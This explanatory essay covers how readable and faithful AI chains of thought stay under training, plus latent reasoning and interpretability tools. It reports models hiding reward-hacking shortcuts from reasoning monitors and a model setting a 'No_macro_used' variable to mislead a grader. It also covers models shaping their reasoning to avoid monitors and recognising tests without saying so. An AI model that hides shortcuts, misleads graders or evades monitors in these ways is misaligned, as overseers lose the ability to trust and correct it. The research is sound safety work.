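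Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them. This looks like the language mixing in R1-Zero and QwQ, which a bilingual reader can follow. But the words were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which looks more like a malfunction. A few such loops could greatly raise the average share of foreign words. If one chain of thought in 100 fell into a loop and half its tokens were Chinese, those tokens would make up 0.5 percent of the total, assuming all the chains were equally long.

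The count also misses strange text written in Latin letters. It would include 证明, a Chinese word meaning "prove" that Mythos 5 inserted into an English sentence about a backup file, but not "verdammt", "disclaim disclaim illusions" or an English word used with a new meaning. A model's reasoning could therefore become much stranger while its share of non-Latin tokens stayed at zero.

There is less evidence about o3's odd words in later OpenAI models. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "marinade" and "illusions", but two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 contain none of the well-known words. 1a3orn thinks OpenAI may have trained the later models on o3's reasoning. If so, they provide little additional evidence about what reinforcement learning does by default. Schoen says the newer models' reasoning is much closer to conventional English, but suspects OpenAI achieved this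 by training the reasoning text directly.

The comparison of Claude models is more systematic. Anthropic had AI investigators put each model through about 2,900 sessions covering a wide range of situations, and another model scored the reasoning for text that was unlike a person's and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher than Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and because the sessions were so varied, the increase was not simply due to one peculiar card game. This happened even though Anthropic had accidentally exposed some of the model's reasoning to the training process, which one might expect to make the reasoning more conventional.

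The cause of the denser text is uncertain. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of its safety assessment against internal discussions. The review lists legibility among several ways Mythos 5 had become worse, and says Anthropic had expected some of these changes as side effects of improving the model in other ways. It doesn't identify which changes were expected. The denser text may therefore be a side effect of particular training choices rather than something that happens to every model as it becomes more capable.

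Longer tasks could also make strange text more common, even if a model is no more likely to start producing it at any given point. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of slipping into a strange style in each 1,000 tokens, and tends to stay in that style afterwards. The chance that it slips at least once in n thousand tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for a chain of 10,000 tokens and 39 percent for one of 500,000. The real probability probably isn't constant, but the calculation fits the finding that Mythos 5's illegible passages came from long attempts. It also means that a test of short questions could miss the problem.

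Comparisons between companies are more reassuring. As nostalgebraist pointed out in the dispute about good starting points, some models more capable than o3 write much clearer reasoning. If better reasoning required stranger text, we would expect the most capable models to write the strangest text, whichever company made them. Within individual companies, some later models do write stranger text than earlier ones on particular measures, and the causes may differ between companies.

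A chain of thought can also become less useful to a reader without becoming strange, because a model can leave information out and still write clear English. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was concealing reasoning inside ordinary and seemingly unrelated text, so the reported decline concerns what the reasoning leaves out.

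## Whether training can keep reasoning readable and honest

Developers could respond to strange reasoning by rewarding text that people can read. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward did this crudely, by counting words in the target language. A better reward would depend on whether a reader could follow the reasoning and spot its mistakes. People read too slowly to grade millions of attempts, so in practice the reader has to be another model.

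### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this idea at OpenAI on school arithmetic problems. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. Pretraining the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. Before the game began, both models trained briefly on human-written derivations.

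Each round of the game has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning, telling it to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

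The new solutions then join the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the data changes. The verifier is too weak to solve every problem itself, so it has to rely on what the prover writes. As the verifier becomes less likely to accept vague steps, the helpful prover has to write its steps clearly.

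The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a group of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the prover earns V′ for a solution that suits its role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, it gets −1 either way. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5:

| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
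|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a plausible mistake. Training went worse when the researchers put correctness first instead. They suspect that the two roles then settled into different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking any mathematics.

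The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then writes that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

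### What readability cost

To test whether people could follow the solutions too, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. They also trained a copy of the prover only for correct answers. This copy became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their judgment suffered most on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

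By the end of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But the game improved the prover's accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60 percent with the game and 80 percent with rewards for correct answers alone, which would imply a starting accuracy of about 40 percent.

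The unintelligible solutions are some evidence against the view that starting from readable reasoning is enough to keep it readable. The prover had started from readable, human-written derivations, and its training included a small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. But a 45-second limit makes any long solution hard to judge, so errors in judging them don't show that the model had begun to write in a code. The researchers could also have stopped training earlier and kept a more readable, less accurate version.

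The game also needs a verifier of the right size. Training was unstable and the solutions were hard to read when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions, but they were also hard to read. So people can't always check text that another model can check, and a developer would still need human readers to find out whether the method was working.

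Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because their prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason however it liked and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification. Kim and Lee tried this with a 7-billion-weight model:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
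| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver, with a second model rewriting its solutions | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The rewriting had almost no downside, and the rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured. However, Kim and Lee didn't test these solutions on people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly for another reason: its prover had to write a checkable proof without reasoning first.

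These losses in accuracy are hard to compare with the slight one from DeepSeek's language reward. A model can earn that reward by choosing different words, whereas the prover's text has to hold up against a reader that checks it for mistakes. The size of the loss seems to depend on how much the reward demands and on whether the model can do its rough work outside the text being judged.

### What a reward on the text changes

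Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can check it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. That may be enough for arithmetic, but developers also read chains of thought to find out whether a model is cheating or intends to do harm, and for that the text has to be faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It can also take a shortcut, which is to write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The developer doesn't want this, so a monitor reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the model mentions a shortcut. With DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, the push on each of four attempts changes as follows:

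| Attempt | Reward without the penalty | Push | Reward with the penalty | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Tries to repair the program and fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.51 |

The penalty discourages shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning, but training reinforces an unmentioned shortcut exactly as much as an honest repair. The model learns whichever is easier, and when the program is hard to repair, it is easier to take the shortcut and leave out the sentence that mentions it. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training favours the attempts in which that sentence happened to be missing.

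*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training. Meanwhile, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

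The first figure means that for every 100 such terms the model used at the start, it used 39 in the same amount of reasoning at the end. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common, so the drop does not mean that the model stopped taking them. The second figure is the share of shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning would miss.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 percent increase means it took 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was cheating much less, even though its cheating had increased.

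In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, presumably from whatever applied the penalty, the model talked about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably suppressed the words. It is less clear that the penalty also made shortcuts more common, since a shortcut that passes the tests earns reward anyway. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become less informative but not worthless. A longer run or a larger penalty might have reduced the mentions further.

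### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded

Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI adopted a similar rule when it developed its first reasoning models. According to Pachocki, the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, released in 2024, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

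Hiding a model's reasoning from customers makes it easier to leave the text alone in training, because a company that shows the reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1, has to care what customers think of it. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's 2024 explanation that hidden reasoning would let the company "read the mind" of the model and perhaps watch for attempts to manipulate users. But OpenAI was assuming that the reasoning was "faithful and legible", and leaving the text alone doesn't guarantee either.

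Willison complains that, under this policy, customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't see. Independent researchers also can't easily check whether the hidden text has stayed readable, so they have to rely on the excerpts and statistics that OpenAI publishes.

Even a developer that wants to follow the policy may find it difficult. Pachocki says models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these messages. The same weights produce the messages and the reasoning, so a model that learns to leave something out of its messages may also leave it out of its reasoning.

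Developers can also reward or penalise reasoning by mistake. Anthropic reports that errors exposed some of Claude Mythos 5's reasoning to rewards during training. A grader that should see only the result may give a lower score when the reasoning reveals a shortcut, and training will then favour attempts that don't reveal it. An accidental reward needn't favour clear writing, so it could make reasoning less faithful without preventing the denser style seen in Mythos 5. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos 5 with a copy trained without the errors.

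Models may also become able to leave things out of their reasoning without being trained to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, according to a benchmark created after Google released the model. Clear reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is less reassuring when a model can control what it writes, although such control isn't evidence that the model hides anything.

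### The dilemma

If training doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning text, the text may drift until people can't follow it. Rewarding the text may keep it readable, but it may then stop reflecting what produced the answer. The prover trained only for correct answers and Google's accident provide some evidence for both dangers, but both experiments were limited and neither shows how a leading model would behave.

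The severity of the second danger probably depends on what the reward measures. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts gives a model a direct reason to hide them, while DeepSeek's language reward does not, because a model can admit a shortcut in good English and still earn the full reward. Rewarding only the form of the text therefore seems safer than rewarding its content, though it could still do harm. If unusual wording helped the model reason, a reward for ordinary wording might lead it to write conventional sentences and do that reasoning elsewhere.

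Developers could test whether rewarding readable reasoning makes it less honest by training three copies of a model on tasks with known shortcuts. They would neither reward nor penalize the first copy's reasoning text, reward the second for using ordinary language, and penalize the third for mentioning shortcuts. If the second copy stayed readable and mentioned as many of its shortcuts as the first, the conflict between readability and honesty would be much less severe than it looks.

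Until someone has such results, there is a good argument against training the chain of thought directly. Developers can see when reasoning becomes unreadable and respond by slowing down or relying on other safeguards, but they may not notice when readable reasoning becomes unfaithful. The argument weakens as the text becomes harder to read, because a chain of thought that nobody can read is of little use to a monitor, even if it is faithful.

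### Possible ways out

One proposal is to teach the model to write clearly before reinforcement learning begins and then not reward its text. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* offers some indirect support because it describes supervised fine-tuning as a stage where developers have a lot of influence over Gemini's behaviour, though the paper is about safety, not readability. The main doubt is whether the effect lasts, because it didn't for the prover trained only for correct answers or for DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model.

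Developers could repeat the fine-tuning whenever the text began to drift. But if they discard every example in which the model admits to a shortcut, the next model will see fewer admissions in training, which could have much the same effect as penalising them directly. It would be safer to select examples for clear wording and keep those that include admissions. Editing has a similar risk, because a person who rewrites a messy chain of thought may remove a detour that led to the answer.

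Having a second model rewrite the reasoning avoids putting training pressure on the original text. This is the most promising option for results that people can check without knowing how the model reached them. If the rewritten solution to an arithmetic problem is sound, it doesn't matter much whether the first model found the answer the same way.

Rewriting is less useful for finding out what the first model was doing. Kim and Lee call a rewriting faithful if it keeps the first model's final answer, which theirs did 99.8 percent of the time. This is a much weaker condition than reflecting the reasoning that produced the answer, since a rewriting model could meet it while turning a lucky guess into a convincing proof. Training encourages this whenever the guess is right, because the rewriting model gets a higher reward for a more convincing text.

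A developer could make the rewriting more trustworthy by rewarding the rewriting model for accuracy instead of persuasiveness. To test accuracy, they could insert a mistake into the original reasoning and check whether it appears in the rewritten version. They could also give the rewritten version back to the first model halfway through a problem and see whether the model continues as it would have from its own text. Both checks would put training pressure only on the rewriting model. But they can't recover a step that the first model never wrote down. Pachocki proposes combining text monitoring with monitors with access to the network's internal activations.

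## Reasoning that is never written down, and the tools for reading it

Every language model does some reasoning that it never writes down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, it does the whole sum inside the network before it writes the answer. Some researchers call this latent reasoning "neuralese". Developers can let a model do more of it by feeding the network's activations, its internal numbers, back in as input instead of turning them into words first. The chain of thought doesn't show this reasoning, so anyone who wants to follow it has to examine the activations.

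### What writing a token discards

To choose a token, a language model passes a list of numbers through its layers in order. The last layer produces a final list, h. The model uses h to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. To choose the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the embedding of the token it just picked as its new input.

That choice discards most of h. Suppose h contains 5,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens. One token carries at most 16 bits of information (2¹⁶ = 65,536). If each number in h also takes 16 bits, h has 5,280 times the capacity of a token. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but h could record that three answers are plausible and that one of them has a problem, while the token can represent only one answer.

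Each layer of the model can look up what the layers below it computed for previous tokens. But a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which limits how many steps the model can take before it has to write something down. Suppose a model has eight layers, and each can follow one link in a chain such as "Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus". To follow 20 links, the model has to write down its position after 8 links and again after 16. If it could send h back to the first layer, it could follow all 20 links without writing anything, and it could keep track of several possible chains at once.

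### Feeding the vector back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where its input at each step is the h from the previous step instead of a token's embedding. A second marker switches it back to writing.

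The model learns this from written solutions, which it first imitates in full. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two latent steps, then the second, and so on until the answer is the only text left. At each stage, they score the model only on the remaining text. Training doesn't reward the model for encoding the deleted steps in h, so it can learn a different way to produce the rest.

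The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with school arithmetic problems and with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures like the terpus:

| Method | Arithmetic | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with a fixed "pause" token instead of h | 24.1% | 96.6% |
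| Coconut without the gradual removal of written steps | 14.4% | 76.1% |

In arithmetic, Coconut recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning and took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. On ProsQA it did much better than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues think this is because h can hold several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle they made the model write a word after each latent step, to see how likely each next step was. After one latent step the most likely word was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. Writing "lempus" after the first step would have committed the model to the wrong branch.

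The pause-token results cast doubt on that explanation. Pause tokens carry no information from one step to the next, yet the model that used them did almost as well on ProsQA. Most of the gain there seems to come from the training schedule, not from feeding h back. The arithmetic results are better evidence for latent steps, since the model that fed h back scored 10 points higher than the one that used pause tokens.

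The last row of the table is more relevant to whether latent reasoning will be alien, because it shows that Coconut did no better than answering immediately when it was trained without written steps to replace one by one. Its hidden steps therefore developed from human-style solutions, and they stayed partly readable. When the researchers converted the first latent step of an arithmetic problem into tokens, it often matched an intermediate result a person would have written.

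Coconut helped larger models less. Compared with answering immediately, it raised the arithmetic score of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 26.0 to 31.7 percent, and the score of one with 8 billion weights from 42.2 to 43.6 percent. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and a successor, CODI, in models of up to 4 billion weights. CODI trains a model to match the internal numbers of a teacher that writes out its reasoning, which ties the hidden steps to written ones more closely than Coconut does.

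### Running the same layers again

Another way to get more steps out of a network is to run some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers, P, turn the text x into an internal form, e. Four more layers, R, then update a state, s, as many times as the user likes, and two final layers, C, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

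e = P(x)
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r
p = C(sᵣ)

The starting state, s₀, is random. With r = 32 loops, these eight layers give the model an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many depths.

The finished model solved none of a set of school arithmetic problems with one loop and between 35 and 42 percent with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. A model trained for about 32 loops will naturally do badly with one, so they also trained an otherwise identical model that always used a single loop. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved about 10 percent of the problems and the single-loop model about 2 percent, though the looped model had done far more computation. The two were much closer on a test of recalling scientific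 facts. That makes sense, because extra steps help a model work out an answer but can't supply a fact it never learned.

The model also wrote out its working in these arithmetic tests, so the loops added hidden steps between the written ones rather than replacing them. The model can stop looping once another loop would barely change its prediction. Under this rule, it averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

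Geiping and colleagues hope that looping will capture reasoning that people can't easily put into words, such as spatial thinking. They plotted the model's state as it changed and found that it moved in orbits when the prompt called for numerical reasoning. These orbits resemble the circles and helices that other models use for addition, which people could understand once someone had explained them.

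*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds the time of another pass through the repeated layers and, in a standard implementation, requires more memory. Its subtitle recommends looping only once. Even so, the design has spread. *LoopSpec* (2026) cites work by Geiping's group on adding loops to pretrained models. It also cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model that its developers trained for use as an agent.

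Looped models may also depend less than Coconut on human examples of reasoning. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped network whose training scores only the final output, so its hidden steps aren't trained to match any examples. This is much like outcome-based training, except that there is no written reasoning to read. *Looped Transformers* (2026) cites an alternative that rewards the intermediate states as well as the result. That gives developers some influence over the hidden steps, but rewarding useful states doesn't necessarily make them understandable.

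### Whether GPT-6 Astra reasons this way

In September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that the technique is recurrent depth, also called looped layers, and that OpenAI used it in part of the network. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use so that the reasoning would stay legible.

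*万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Pachocki also said the longest chain of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In Geiping's model, 32 loops multiply the depth by more than 16. If Pachocki is right, Astra can take somewhat more hidden steps per token than older models, but far fewer than looping makes possible.

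Kahn writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. This is true of some looped designs but not of others, such as Geiping's. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, also says that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't stop the model writing its reasoning down. He accepts that a model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but says the same would be true of a larger model without loops. He thinks Astra writes less mainly because it makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct.

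Some critics Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about what would follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He asked for an industry standard with technical specifications. Such a standard could limit the number of steps a network may take between tokens, and the limit would apply to large ordinary models as well as looped ones.

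### Why OpenAI can rely less on written reasoning

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons, and looped layers were not among them.

His first reason is that reasoning gets mixed with messages that developers have to supervise. This makes it less trustworthy, but the reasoning is still written down.

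The second is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models answered ordinary test questions while following an instruction about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

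The third is that better pretraining has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Of the three, this is the most relevant to latent reasoning, because it means that models do more of their reasoning without it appearing in the text. Pachocki gives no figures for it, but the system card supports it indirectly, reporting that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and that more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words.

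In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question mostly tests memory, so a correct answer doesn't show that Astra can do a long calculation without writing it down. To test that, OpenAI could have several generations of models answer without writing anything first and compare the longest problems each can solve.

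Besides leaving out steps, a chain of thought can give a misleading reason for an answer. In a set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. Oddly, its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

Since Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning in unrelated text, its ability to evade monitors may be limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down. If Pachocki's third trend continues, each generation of models will be able to do more of those tasks, even if models get no better at hiding reasoning in text. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025) calls it luck that hard problems have so far forced models to reason in text that people can read.

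### Probes, dictionaries and circuits

Researchers can read a model's activations even when the model outputs no text. The simplest tool is the probe, the weighted sum of activations that researchers used to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. To build a probe that detects whether a model represents its user as a Russian speaker, researchers would collect activations from conversations with Russian speakers and with other people, then train the probe to distinguish the two sets.

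Even a probe that is accurate on new conversations may be detecting information that the model doesn't use. A stronger check is steering, in which researchers add the probe's direction to the model's activations. If the model starts answering in Russian, the direction probably matters to its behaviour. Researchers should also separately test a random direction of the same size, because any large change to the activations may alter the output.

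A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list. They address the problem that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The autoencoder is a small second network that tries to rewrite each activation vector, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

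f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The list f gives the strength of each dictionary entry, or feature, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, x̂. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly in two ways. It can add 1.2 times the first direction to 1.6 times the second, for a total strength of 2.8, or use 2 times the third, for a total of 2. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.28 and 0.20, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that this feature corresponds to one concept, but the loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

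The output is a list of numbered features without names. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of them, with the words that each makes more or less likely. One feature from a dictionary of 24,576 makes "clean" and the word ending "liness" more likely, and fragments such as "yip" and "sson" less likely. A careful researcher would check the obvious label, "cleanliness", because "liness" also ends "loneliness" and "friendliness". They would look at the passages that activate the feature, then test whether the label predicts its activity in new ones.

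Circuit tracing connects features into an explanation of one output. It takes a prompt and the token that the model wrote next, and produces a graph whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to that token. If one feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to another has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the other. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to find the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. To check a graph, researchers suppress a feature inside the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

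Neuronpedia also reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations have jointly replicated and extended this work. Replication matters because people choose which features to group together and what to call the groups, so two teams could interpret the same graph differently. Even a correct graph covers only one prompt and one output, so a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens would need thousands of graphs.

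### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace the numbered dictionary with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector, h, and writes a few short paragraphs, z, about what it contains. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

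‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The method thus makes up for the lack of a correct explanation to compare with, since a description that left out everything important would make a poor reconstruction.

The researchers report the share of the variation in the activation h that the reconstruction captures. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70 percent. Their finished systems reached 60 to 80 percent.

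This work also bears on whether reinforcement learning leads to private languages. Training rewards the verbaliser for accurate reconstruction, so it would equally reward a code that only the reconstructor could decode. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on readable summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbaliser for moving far from its starting point.

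They then tested the finished explanations for a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got steadily worse during training. A reward that ignored readability produced gibberish from one starting point and slightly clumsy English from another, which gives some support to both sides of the debate about readable reasoning. The researchers expect that enough further training would lead to a hidden code.

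The explanations also contain falsehoods. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so this test can't show whether a particular claim is true.

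People can check claims about the input text against the text itself, but they can't do this for claims about what the model is thinking, so the researchers used other methods. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Circuit tracing supported this, finding a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool returned anything.

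The researchers also edited explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to replace rabbits with mice, habits with houses and carrots with cheese. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the explanation described a real plan, though some of the altered lines made little sense.

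Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, describes a case in which the model's activations revealed something missing from its written reasoning. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway, and added a line to its script that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written reasoning did not explain this, but the explanations of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead the grader that would mark the task.

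Anyone who read the script closely could have seen that the variable was false. The activations added a likely motive, which would help a developer decide whether to treat the line as a slip or as cheating. The verbaliser could have made up the motive, so one explanation of one transcript isn't proof. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a simpler experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the instructions showed a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model accordingly, it gave more odd numbers. The effect was fragile and did not reappear in the public version of the model.

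The same method suggests that models often recognise tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and looked for any explanation that mentioned a test. More than 5 percent of transcripts had at least one such explanation in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4 percent in ordinary coding sessions. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Counting a transcript because of a single token makes false alarms more likely, so the comparison between evaluations and ordinary use is more informative than the percentages themselves.

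The method takes too much compute to use on everything. Each explanation runs to about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text, which another model would have to summarise. Developers will probably use the method on passages already flagged by tools that need less compute, such as probes.

### Concepts without names

All these tools depend on human vocabulary at some point, which is a problem if a model has concepts that people lack. A probe will miss such a concept because nobody knows to look for it. A sparse autoencoder may find it, but somebody then has to label it, and the nearest familiar word may be wrong.

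A wrong label can look very accurate. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 passages, and researchers label it "threats". The label fits 90 of those 100 passages and 10 of the other 900. It is right for 98 percent of the passages, but the 20 exceptions may be exactly where the model's concept differs from ours. Researchers who dismissed them as noise would miss any such difference. They could instead look for a pattern in the exceptions, or test whether people who had studied many examples predicted when the feature was active better than people who knew only the label. The AlphaZero researchers avoided the problem by teaching grandmasters from examples without naming the concepts.

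Natural language autoencoders can do better than single words, because a long description may describe a concept that has no name. But they learn their style of description from another model's guesses about what a language model would notice in a text, and those guesses probably favour familiar ideas. The 20 to 40 percent of the variation that the explanations don't capture could include unfamiliar concepts or just be unimportant detail, and the score doesn't measure which.

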